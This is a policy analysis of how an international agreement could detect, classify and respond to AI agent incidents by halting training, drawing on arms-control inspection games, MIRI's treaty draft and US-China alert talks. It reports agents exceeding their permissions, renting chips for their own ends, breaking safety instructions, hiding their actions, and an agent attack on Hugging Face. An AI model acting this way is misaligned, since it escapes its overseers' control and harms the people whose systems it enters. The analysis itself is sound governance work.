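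*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower needs about twelve months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge spreading from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. If both stop, the gap stays the same but the number of chips keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that cheated could catch up. In this scenario, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A long halt therefore makes the leader less secure even when both countries comply. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real country's position.

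Governments also disagree about M. A government that thinks catastrophe is likely will set M far higher than one that sees AI mainly as a source of growth and military strength. The table shows how two honest governments judge the same flagged incident when both accept that it has an 8% chance of being dangerous.

| | Host state, ahead in AI | Complaining state, behind in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false halt (F) | 2 | 0.5 |
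| Cost of a missed trigger (M) | 10 | 20 |
| Threshold | 17% | 2.4% |
| Decision at 8% | Continue training | Halt |

Sharing more evidence might not end this disagreement, because the two governments already agree on the evidence. If a treaty body halts training when the probability of power-seeking reaches 4.8%, both will be tempted to argue about the probability instead. The host state could avoid a halt by lowering the estimate from 8% to 4%, perhaps by making a benign reading sound a little more plausible. A complaining state could trigger one by raising an honest estimate of 3% to 5%. Few people can tell 3% from 5% when arguing about what an agent was doing, so a low threshold rewards small exaggerations on both sides.

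If a complaining state gains from its rival's losses, F can even be negative, and the state would then favor a halt whatever the evidence showed. A state with no frontier developers would probably have a small positive F, so it would think almost any suspicion justified a halt. Attitudes to verification also tend to follow wider political shifts, as SIPRI observed during the Cold War. A government already expecting conflict would probably start with a higher estimate of the chance of danger.

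### When the parties react to the rule

The threshold would affect how often incidents happen, because governments and developers would adjust to it. The formula leaves out this effect. Game theorists have modelled this kind of adjustment, mostly for deliberate cheating, and their results fit some parts of a halt agreement better than others.

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a game between an inspector and an inspected party that may gain by breaking a rule. The inspector looks for a scheme that makes obeying the rule the better choice for the inspected party. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time, after which detecting a violation no longer serves the agreement's purpose.

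In Gan's model, a country gets 2.5 units if both sides respect the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught in time, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and resumes its own programme. Cheating therefore either gains 0.7 or loses 1.5, and it is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. This threshold has the same form as F / (F + M), which Aambø (2026) derives in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* for an attacker deciding whether to risk retaliation by an alliance.

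A 32% chance of detection would deter a calculating government, although a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. The same rate would be far too low for catching dangerous agents, because the treaty's penalties would not deter an agent that escapes its controls through a training flaw. Breach findings can therefore work with a low detection rate, but trigger findings need a much higher one.

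Gaps in monitoring also matter more for deliberate cheating than for accidents. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, a rational cheat uses the route where detection is least likely. If three routes have detection rates of 90%, 90% and 30%, the system detects cheating only about 30% of the time. Accidents are not planned to avoid detection, so some would happen where monitoring is good.

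Weissenberger distinguishes three types of treaty partner: one that always complies, one that always violates, and one that would like to violate but can be deterred by a good enough inspection system. If the deterrable type is likely enough, the inspector should set the alarm level to deter it. Otherwise, the inspector should weigh the costs by their probabilities, as F / (F + M) does. Under a halt agreement, the host state could be deterrable when it decides whether to report an incident or preserve the logs, even if nobody could have deterred the AI agent. Drafters could reasonably use the formula for trigger findings and a deterrence calculation for concealment.

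Weissenberger also warns that the best alarm level is only just strict enough to deter violations. If the inspector sets it slightly too loosely, the partner switches from complying to violating and the inspector's payoff drops sharply, so it makes sense to set it a little stricter.

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, asks what keeps an arms agreement going when no third party can enforce it. One of his paradoxes is that governments will use verification technology less often as it improves, probably because better technology deters cheating with fewer inspections. With Gan's payoffs, inspections that catch cheating half the time would be needed in about 64% of periods, while inspections that catch it 80% of the time would be needed in only about 40%. Infrequent inspections therefore don't necessarily mean that verification is being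 neglected.

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argues that a better verification system may give more ambiguous evidence, because the other side would hardly dare to cheat under it. American officials in the Cold War wanted systems that would give clear evidence about Soviet compliance. Suppose a weak system is 4 times as likely to raise an alarm over cheating as over compliance, and a rival cheats half the time. An alarm then means an 80% chance of cheating. If a strong system is 18 times as likely to raise an alarm over cheating, but the rival cheats only 5% of the time because it fears getting caught, an alarm means about a 49% chance. The strong system still deters more violations and could also raise fewer false alarms.

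O'Neill's argument applies to host states that might hide incidents. It applies less well to the AI agents, which would misbehave less often only if the treaty pushed developers to train and contain them better.

**Cooperation under noisy signals.** A cartel is a group of firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study firms that can see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a firm cheated or that demand was weak. The firms can sustain the cartel by fighting a price war for a fixed period whenever the price falls below a set level, then cooperating again. In the model no firm cheats, so every price war is caused by weak demand. But if the firms stopped punishing low prices, cheating would be profitable.

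A halt agreement could require a halt of fixed length after any serious signal, whatever the cause turned out to be. It would accept some false halts in order to keep developers careful. Suppose lax containment saves a developer 1 unit a year and raises its yearly chance of an incident from 10% to 30%. A halt then has to cost the developer at least 5 units to make good containment worthwhile. This conflicts with the case for short interim halts, which do less harm after a false alarm but also give developers less reason to prevent the next incident. Combining a short general halt with a longer suspension for the developer responsible might limit that harm and still give developers a reason to be careful.

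The comparison is seriously weak because all the firms see the same price, while an AI incident may be visible only to the company and its government. A halt triggered by any bad signal would therefore also give them a reason to hide incidents. The agreement would have to punish concealment more severely than incidents.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models one defender and several possible attackers. The defender sees a noisy signal of whether an attack occurred and who carried it out, so it can raise a false alarm, miss an attack, or blame the wrong party. It gains by retaliating against the actual attacker and loses by retaliating against anyone else.

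Two incidents in computer security show how suspicion can fall on the wrong country. In 1998 American investigators blamed Iraq for break-ins at military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The team found a room of servers that the real attackers, three teenagers in California and Israel, had used as a relay. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee warned the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

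In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Better detection can weaken it if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute, because a defender who might be blaming the wrong party hesitates to retaliate. More certainty can also weaken deterrence when a signal is already strong enough for the defender to retaliate. Splitting that signal into a stronger and a weaker version may lead the defender not to retaliate after the weaker one, and potential attackers will then be less deterred.

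Baliga and colleagues also find that one attacker's aggression draws suspicion away from the others. AI agents could similarly draw suspicion away from governments. If agents often break into foreign systems by accident, a government that orders a break-in can expect its victims to suspect an agent first. Fewer accidents would make deliberate attacks easier to deter.

They conclude that a defender does better by committing to a policy in advance, though not necessarily to harsher retaliation after every signal. Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but do not specify what response would deter violations. These models suggest that drafters cannot put off deciding the response, because the effect of detection depends on what the parties expect to follow it.

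All these results depend on simple assumptions. Gan, for example, assumes that every finding is true, and notes that false findings could make cooperation harder.

### Whether anyone can estimate M

A sceptic could object that the calculation depends on M, the cost of a missed halt, which nobody knows. Governments can roughly estimate F, the cost of a false halt, from lost revenue and delayed products. But M may include the loss of control over advanced AI, and there are no past cases to measure. Gan needed values for national survival and strategic control, wrote that no evidence guides them, and used illustrative ones.

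The results depend heavily on such choices. When Gan puts the risk of catastrophe in an unrestrained race at about 80%, cooperation is sustainable between roughly months 6 and 10 of a pause, but at 28% it lasts about three days. The sceptic would add that a formula with invented inputs only makes a political decision look scientific.

Governments can't avoid this judgement by refusing to write it down. A government that lets training continue after an incident with an 8% chance of being dangerous is acting as if M were less than about eleven times F. Stating the ratio at least lets other governments challenge it.

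Rough values of M and F are also enough to decide many incidents. Suppose one government thinks M is twice F and another thinks it is eighty times F, so their thresholds for halting are 33% and about 1.2%. Both would halt at a 62% chance of danger and continue training at 0.9%. They would disagree only about incidents between the two thresholds, though the flagged incidents at 8% fall in that range.

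Negotiators could also bargain over error rates without agreeing on M. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms, 90% and 1% without putting a figure on the harm a nuclear bomb would do. Parties to a halt agreement could decide how many false halts a year they would accept, and examiners could set their test accordingly. This seems the most practical reply, although somebody would still have to decide how many missed dangers to accept in return.

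The objection is strongest when M is extreme. If one government believes that a missed trigger could end in human extinction and puts no upper limit on M, its threshold falls to zero and every incident justifies a halt. That is an argument for capping compute from the first day instead of waiting for an incident. If another government believes that falling behind in AI would destroy it, it will set F just as high, and the formula can't be used to choose between the two estimates.

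The probability of danger is nearly as uncertain as M. If ten of the 200 reported incidents were dangerous instead of one, each flagged incident would have a 49% chance of being dangerous, up from 8%. Examiners could narrow that range by recording how incidents turned out over several years, but a halt agreement would need a threshold before those records existed.

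## Who would classify the incident and by what vote

Once negotiators have chosen a threshold, somebody has to apply it to each incident. Koopmanschap and Barten count a dispute-resolution institution among the basic components of any international AI agreement, but their analysis covers only verification and enforcement technology. The drafters who do describe an institution mostly intended it for other tasks, such as approving training runs.

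### Six possible deciders

| Decider | What it would know | Independence | Likely speed | How a government could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Nearly everything, since it can compel its developer | None in its own case | Hours or days | It clears itself |
| Bilateral commission | What each side chooses to show | Each half represents a party | Months or years | Either side withholds agreement |
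| Technical secretariat | A great deal, if it gets access | Depends on who appoints and pays its staff | Weeks to many months | Refuse access, or go after its budget or mandate |
| Political board | What the secretariat and members' intelligence services report | Members vote on their interests | Months or years | Lobby for abstentions, or use a veto if there is one |
| Scientific panel | Published evidence and whatever developers volunteer | Good, if members serve as individuals | Months | Reject its mandate or ignore its requests |
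| Court or arbitral tribunal | What the parties file, plus its own experts | The strongest of the six | Usually years | Refuse to take part, or ignore the ruling |

At present the host state classifies the incident, usually by accepting its developer's account. It is also the only government that can lawfully order the developer to stop, so any agreement would depend on it in the first hours. Rivals will discount its verdict when it clears itself. They would find a confession more convincing, but a confession should halt only the host state's own training until somebody else has confirmed it. If it triggered a general halt without a vote, a host state that was losing the race could confess to a harmless incident to stop the leader.

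A bilateral commission like the Cold War's Standing Consultative Commission can clear up misunderstandings, but neither side can outvote the other. Adding a neutral chair with a casting vote would break ties and turn the commission into a small arbitral tribunal.

A technical secretariat could come closest to matching the host state's knowledge, but a government that dislikes its findings can try to shut it down. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The panel had been reporting on arms transfers from North Korea to Russia. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members had voted to keep it, but it closed the following month. A secretariat whose mandate runs until members vote to end it would be less exposed than one that needs regular renewal.

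Both leading AI powers have defied international judges. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea in a case brought by the Philippines. China had refused to take part and rejected the ruling.

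The Philippines waited three and a half years for that ruling. Tribunals can work faster, and the one that sits at each Olympic Games aims to rule within 24 hours. But athletes accept its authority before they compete, and most of its cases are much simpler than judging an agent's motives. A tribunal would probably suit breach findings better than trigger findings, because a delay of some months would do less harm in breach cases. It could also review afterwards whether examiners had followed the rules.

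### MIRI's council of two

MIRI's November draft has the fullest rules on who would decide. An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as acting by unanimous consensus, so while those are the only two members, either can block any decision. The Coalition Technical Body, the draft's technical secretariat, tracks chips, monitors training and can order pauses. Any Council member can veto the Body's decisions.

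Suppose an American developer's agent misbehaves and China complains. The case would go roughly like this:

1. China raises a concern under the article on disputes, which covers "ambiguous situations" as well as possible breaches, and the United States gives its explanation.
2. China is not satisfied and asks for a challenge inspection, which means a visit to a suspected site at another party's request. The Council has to approve it by consensus, so the United States can refuse.
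3. China asks the Council to rule on the incident. That also takes consensus.
4. The Technical Body orders a pause on its own authority. The United States vetoes it.

The Council's rules don't require a member to stand aside when the case concerns its own developer. A host state on the Council can therefore block a finding about itself at every stage. If the incident happened in France, France would have no veto, but the United States or China could veto a finding on its behalf.

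Either country could also obstruct the process less openly. The inspected state has to approve the inspection team's members, and no state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, so a Director-General who had ruled against either country could expect to lose a second term. The Council also has to agree on the budget.

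Scher and colleagues cite older institutions as models, but the voting rules differ. They base their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the accused state cannot block an inspection alone. They compare their Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has no vetoes and has found states in non-compliance over their objections.

They give several reasons for this design. The United States and China are the preeminent AI powers, no agreement would work without both, and powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. Having few decision-makers also lets the parties change the agreement quickly as the technology changes. The Technical Body can act fast because it needs no prior vote, though its decisions can be vetoed.

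The argument most relevant to disputes is that neither government would trust a shared verdict. Under the draft, each does its own verification with its own intelligence services, and the Technical Body must give both governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Each side can therefore reach its own conclusion even if the other vetoes a joint finding. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

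That argument has merit, but *Verification for International AI Governance* casts doubt on how much a government could learn alone. It concludes that states cannot reliably see what computations another state runs, so techniques that don't need that state's cooperation are of limited use here. The Technical Body's unfiltered data would help, but mostly with declared training runs and chips. The same report rates agreements to detect and respond to emergencies in computing as only "maybe" verifiable, even after five years of serious effort.

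A private conclusion also gives the complaining state little basis for action. The draft lets states take Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks on AI projects to military strikes, but only on credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. An agent that takes extra chips while running on an old model is not evidence of that. If a state on the Council acted anyway, the Council would have to review the action, and that state could veto any criticism.

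The veto does less damage in MIRI's own plan than it would in an agreement that halts training only after an incident. The plan's cap bans large training runs and requires both governments to approve medium-sized ones, so either side's veto favours caution. If drafters used the same Council without the cap, in an agreement under which training continues until somebody finds that a trigger has been met, either side's veto would keep training going.

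The draft gives the Director-General an emergency power that partly avoids this problem. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the training limits immediately, for up to thirty days without Council approval. After a bad incident, the Director-General could lower the limits enough to stop most training without anybody classifying the incident. But the draft does not exempt emergency changes from the general veto over the Technical Body's decisions, so that veto may apply from the first day.

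The version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* has a different council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two-year terms. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, and two-thirds can appoint or dismiss the Director-General. China could not block an inspection in China unless enough other members agreed with it. Without a veto, findings would be easier to reach, but signatures would be harder to get because the governments that matter most would have to accept that they could be outvoted.

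### A network of safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues would leave the judgement to the national AI safety institutes that audit models under their proposed conditional treaty. The institutes are better suited to this than a council of diplomats for two reasons. Their staff already know how to test models, and they would be judging whether a model is too dangerous to develop further. That question is closer to the probability of danger in the halting formula than the question of whether an engineer's wording gave permission.

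Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction, because the tests require security clearance and close access to the model. Institutes would then have to accept one another's results. In a disputed incident, the host state's own institute would in practice decide, and the complaining state would have agreed in advance to accept its findings.

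Institutes have tested foreign models before. The British and American institutes jointly evaluated two American models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two countries are close allies and the developers cooperated. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025, the countries with institutes included the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and France. China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. China could reasonably expect to lose a vote of the network.

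Scholefield and colleagues do not say what happens when institutes disagree. They describe the network as having authority to pause development, but they give states the final responsibility for enforcing a pause. The host state would therefore have to carry out a judgement it might not share.

They are also unclear about whether development should continue when the institutes are in doubt. In one sentence, institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that doubt should stop development. In the next, states pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that doubt lets it continue. Most institutes would be in doubt after an ambiguous agent incident, so the outcome would depend on which sentence was applied.

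Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might conduct inspections to reduce suspicion between states. Adding such a body to the network would help most when the host state's institute has cleared a domestic developer.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looks more neutral. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 and in February 2026 appointed 40 experts from all regions to serve until February 2029. The vote to appoint them was 117 to 2, according to the United Nations, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States had asked for the vote and objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, UNRIC reported in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

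The panel has already assessed one real incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in a brief published on 21 September 2026, about two months after the attack. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), describes the immediate lesson as the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system rather than in a laboratory.

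That is nearly a finding about power-seeking, and an international body produced it soon enough to be useful. But the panel had no trigger to apply and could not order a halt, so neither the United States nor OpenAI had much reason to fight over its wording. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable. That is sensible for scientists, but it would not be enough for a treaty body to decide whether to stop training.

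The panel's main job is to write an annual report that analyses existing research. It cannot demand logs from a developer or inspect a data centre. It would need a new mandate to decide cases, and the United States already opposes its current one.

Changing the job of the UN's AI panel might also damage it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, describes a fragile balance between governments, which want science that takes account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be believed. If a single finding by the panel could stop an industry, governments would care much more about who sat on the panel.

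The panel would be more useful before any incident. It could say what evidence separates a power-seeking agent from a reckless one, and the states could write its answer into the agreement. It could also keep a list of experts from whom a secretariat would draw its examiners. Both tasks need scientific credibility but don't require the panel to accuse a particular country.

### What happens when nobody agrees

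In its first report, published in July 2026, the panel said that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The deciding body will therefore often have to choose whether to act while its members still disagree. If it fails to decide, the treaty's default determines the outcome, and existing treaties set very different defaults.

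A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a site in another member state. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can block the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if three-quarters of all its members judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. No government used this right in the convention's first 25 years. They may have feared retaliatory requests or the consequences if inspectors found nothing.

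Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not in force, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour out of 51, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Once inspectors have started work and sent in their first progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes to stop it.

**Trade disputes.** Before 1995 a government that lost a case under the world trade rules could block the ruling. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), members adopt a ruling unless every one of them objects, including the government that won, so adoption became nearly automatic. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and the United States, which accused the judges of exceeding their powers, blocked new appointments. Since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear appeals, so a government that loses can again block the ruling by appealing it.

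**UN sanctions on Iran.** The Security Council lifted its sanctions after the 2015 nuclear deal but included a way to bring them back. If a participant in the deal reported serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, but none could veto the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and only four backed a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay. The sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China called the step legally void and refused to recognise it.

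Suppose a 15-member council considers an agent incident. Five members, including the complaining state, want a general halt. Six, including the host state, oppose it, and four abstain. The table keeps these votes the same in every row to show how much the default matters.

| Rule | Modelled on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Every member must vote for the halt | MIRI's November draft | Training continues |
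| At least 8 of 15 must vote for it | The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* | Training continues |
| At least 9 of 15 must vote for it | Test-ban inspections | Training continues |
| Halt unless 12 of 15 object | Chemical weapons inspections | Halt |
| Halt unless all 15 object | WTO rulings | Halt |
| Halt unless 9 of 15 vote to continue, with no veto | UN sanctions on Iran | Halt |

The four abstentions decide the result, and the default rule determines which side they help. They help the host state if a halt needs votes in favour, and the complaining state if stopping a halt needs votes against. Since most members would rather not offend either great power, many would abstain, so the negotiators' choice of default would decide a good share of future cases.

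When action is the default, governments still fight, but over a different part of the process. In the WTO they fought over the judges instead of the rulings. If a secretariat's report could stop training everywhere unless 12 governments objected, every government would fight over who wrote the report. In the Iranian case the dispute shifted to compliance. Russia and China could not block the decision, so they rejected it, and nobody could make them enforce the sanctions.

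These precedents somewhat strengthen MIRI's case for the veto, since a halt in the United States or China would need that country's government to enforce it, whatever a council decided. But a state that vetoes a finding stays within the rules. Without a veto, it would have to break them visibly to refuse a halt, and other governments could respond with a breach finding. Removing the veto would therefore discourage refusal, even where it could not prevent it.

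Whether a step goes ahead by default should probably depend on how much harm it could do. An unnecessary inspection does little harm, so it makes sense for inspections to go ahead unless a large majority objects, with neither the accused nor the accuser voting. The UN Charter already tells Security Council members to abstain on some disputes to which they are parties, but members have mostly ignored that rule, so a halt agreement would do better to exclude the parties' votes automatically. A long general halt could do a great deal of harm and would need the cooperation of many governments, which is a reason to require votes in favour. Both superpowers would probably insist on that requirement before signing.

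### The nine-hour copy under three designs

Suppose the host state and the complaining state in the invented case are the two superpowers. The agent, as before, rented 64 chips from a cloud company in a third country.

**A council of two.** 64 H100s are four times the number that MIRI's November draft allows to operate outside a declared facility, so the cloud company's machines would be monitored, and the Technical Body would have to pass its records to both superpowers. The complaining state could learn when the rental started and ended without asking the host state, which is an advantage over every other design here.

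The complaining state could not get much further. The host state could refuse an inspection of the developer's offices and veto any pause. The clause on pauses concerns training runs anyway, and this model finished training months ago. The complaining state would have only a strong suspicion, which it could make public. Large training runs would still be banned under MIRI's plan, but the host state would go on training under an agreement that waited for a trigger.

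If a network of institutes classified the incident, the host state's institute could have the logs within days and re-run the sealed model. It might find that the second copy usually gives up its chips when the job ends, and conclude that the agent was careless but the model is safe to develop further. That conclusion might well be right, but the complaining state's institute would see a summary and could not test the model in depth itself. It would have to accept the result or break its promise to recognise other institutes' work.

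If the institute found that the incident was power-seeking, its government would have to stop a leading national company based on its own officials' finding. An institute with legal protection from ministers might deliver that verdict, but one whose director the government could dismiss might ask for more tests instead. The institutes could pause the model's development without stopping other developers, so their verdict would do less harm if it was wrong than one that stopped everyone, but it would also do less good if other developers' models had the same flaw.

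**A secretariat classifies the incident, and its report stands unless the council objects.** The complaining state asks for an inspection, and the host state has no vote on whether it happens. The examiners get everything except the training records. They again estimate a 65% chance that the agent exceeded its permission and a 15% chance that it wanted computing power for its own ends.

If the trigger covers any unauthorised gain and the standard is reasonable grounds, that report meets it. Unless 12 of the council's 15 members object, training stops in every member state because of nine hours of rented chip use, which would have cost between $1,000 and $2,000 at 2025 prices. With the superpowers excluded, only 13 members can vote, so two abstentions guarantee the halt. If the trigger covers only agents that gather power for their own ends, the report does not meet it, so the council has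 nothing to object to and training continues.

The designs would differ most over the variant in which the copy kept renting chips for three hours after its job was done. In the third design, the earlier estimate of 40% would be enough for a halt even under the narrow trigger. Under the council of two, the complaining state would see the same evidence, but the host state would veto the finding. In the network, the host state's institute would probably know first, and whether anyone else found out would depend on what it put in its summary.

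## Alerts, interim halts and the end of a halt

A council or secretariat can start work on an incident only after someone reports it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. This is the only part of the process that both governments have promised to build.

### The American-Chinese alert channel

On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)). China's commerce ministry described the AI talks during that month's trade negotiations as the two countries' first AI dialogue (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round in November,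 and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved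 in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the AI dialogue by early December. The November round may have become part of the leaders' meeting, or may not have happened. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

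The channel is still mostly at the planning stage. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements do not explain what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. The two governments also describe its coverage differently. China refers to "AI-related incidents", while Bessent, using the Trump administration's preferred term, described serious incidents involving a government's own "super intelligence" models. Under the American wording, an incident involving an agent that runs on a small or old model might not count.

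The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1971. In an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Three features of that text would suit AI incidents:

- A government had to report an incident even if it could not explain it.
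- The side whose weapon was involved had to try at once to make it harmless, without waiting for anyone to agree on the cause.
- Either side could ask the other for information. Bessent's description has each government reporting on its own models, and nothing public suggests that China could use the channel to ask about an American incident.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and American diplomats could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

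The telephones worked in all three cases, but China refused to talk as a way of showing that it considered itself the injured party. A government that learns a foreign AI agent has broken into its systems might react the same way. Written alerts would help, because they arrive whether or not anyone picks up, and so would using the channel regularly. The nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement have staff on duty around the clock, and the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 routine notifications under the New START treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for regular communication between Washington and Beijing.

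### Deadlines for an explanation

An alert or a complaint should lead to an explanation. MIRI's November draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets tighter deadlines than the Chemical Weapons Convention, because AI moves faster.

| Step | MIRI's November draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a concern | 36 hours | No separate deadline |
| Explain the situation | 5 days | 10 days |
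| Council decides on an inspection | No deadline, and it must agree by consensus | 12 hours to block it |
| Let inspectors in | 24 hours after the Council calls for the inspection | Up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country |

Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting on their own, but concede that even five days may be too long. If a state waited for an explanation before requesting an inspection, inspectors would arrive on the sixth day at the earliest, even if the Council agreed at once.

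Five days is also too short for most governments to find out what happened. Anthropic published one interpretation of its Claude break-ins and withdrew it 41 days later, after rerunning the models. The company had full access to its own records, and no rival government was pressing it for an answer. A host state's five-day explanation should therefore count as provisional, and the state should be able to correct it without the correction being treated as evidence of a lie. Otherwise, a state would be safest giving a vague explanation.

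Preserving the evidence is more urgent. MIRI's draft lets officials from another party watch the site during the 24 hours before an inspection and search people and vehicles leaving it. This could stop people from smuggling out chips, but a developer can delete logs without anyone leaving the building. An automatic order to preserve the logs and the model would help more. The host state could obey it within hours, before it knew what had happened and without conceding anything.

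### Who could order an interim halt

An interim halt is a short, limited stop while examiners establish the facts. The host state can order one fastest, and a developer can act alone, as OpenAI did in September 2026. But rivals could not rely on the host state to stop a leading company over an incident the state considers harmless. Starting a halt automatically after any complaint would go too far, because a state that was behind could stop its rival's training just by filing one.

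The Director-General's thirty-day emergency power in MIRI's draft offers a middle course, if neither superpower vetoes its use. The power covers the limits on training runs, the size of chip clusters exempt from monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The draft does not rule out a second emergency change when the first lapses. A halt agreement should settle whether this is allowed, because a series of thirty-day halts could otherwise become permanent without a vote.

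Tighter limits on training would not directly stop an agent running on a finished model, so an interim halt after an agent incident should begin with the agent, its copies and any other agents with the same model and permissions. It should exempt re-runs, which examiners need for their investigation.

One possible design, which no existing draft contains, would widen the halt as the evidence grew:

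| Longest duration | What stops | Who orders it | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | The agent, its copies and similar agents | Host state, as soon as it sends or receives an alert | Agents restart unless the secretariat objects |
| 6 more days | The developer's training runs that build on the same model or methods | Head of the technical secretariat | Training resumes unless examiners find stronger evidence |
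| 30 more days | Frontier training in all parties | Political board, by a vote in favour | Training resumes unless the board votes again |

Stopping a training run for a few days does little technical damage because developers routinely save copies of the model and can resume from the latest one. They lose mainly time and the cost of idle chips. The other parties lose nothing until the last stage, so they should be less inclined to clear the host state just to protect their own industries.

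### Halting first or judging first

The best argument for halting training before investigating is that it changes who benefits from delay. If training continues during an investigation, the host state gains from every postponed interview and missing file, but once training has stopped, it has a reason to hand over the logs and clear itself quickly. In the earlier worked example, six-day halts also led to lower total losses than either never halting or halting for a month after every flag.

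A halt gives the complaining state a reason to delay, because it could keep asking for more evidence while its rival's chips stood idle. Automatic expiry limits this, but it also lets a host state wait out the halt by withholding files. An agreement could pause the countdown to expiry for the host state alone while it withheld evidence from an agreed list, and let the halt expire on schedule for everyone else. The host state could then neither escape the halt by withholding evidence nor keep its rivals under the halt by doing so.

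States would also need a reason not to complain too often. A halt agreement could cap the number of interim halts, as MIRI's draft caps challenge inspections. Courts in many countries require a party seeking an urgent injunction to promise to compensate the other side if it loses the case. The agreement could likewise penalize a state whose complaints repeatedly proved groundless by suspending its right to request halts.

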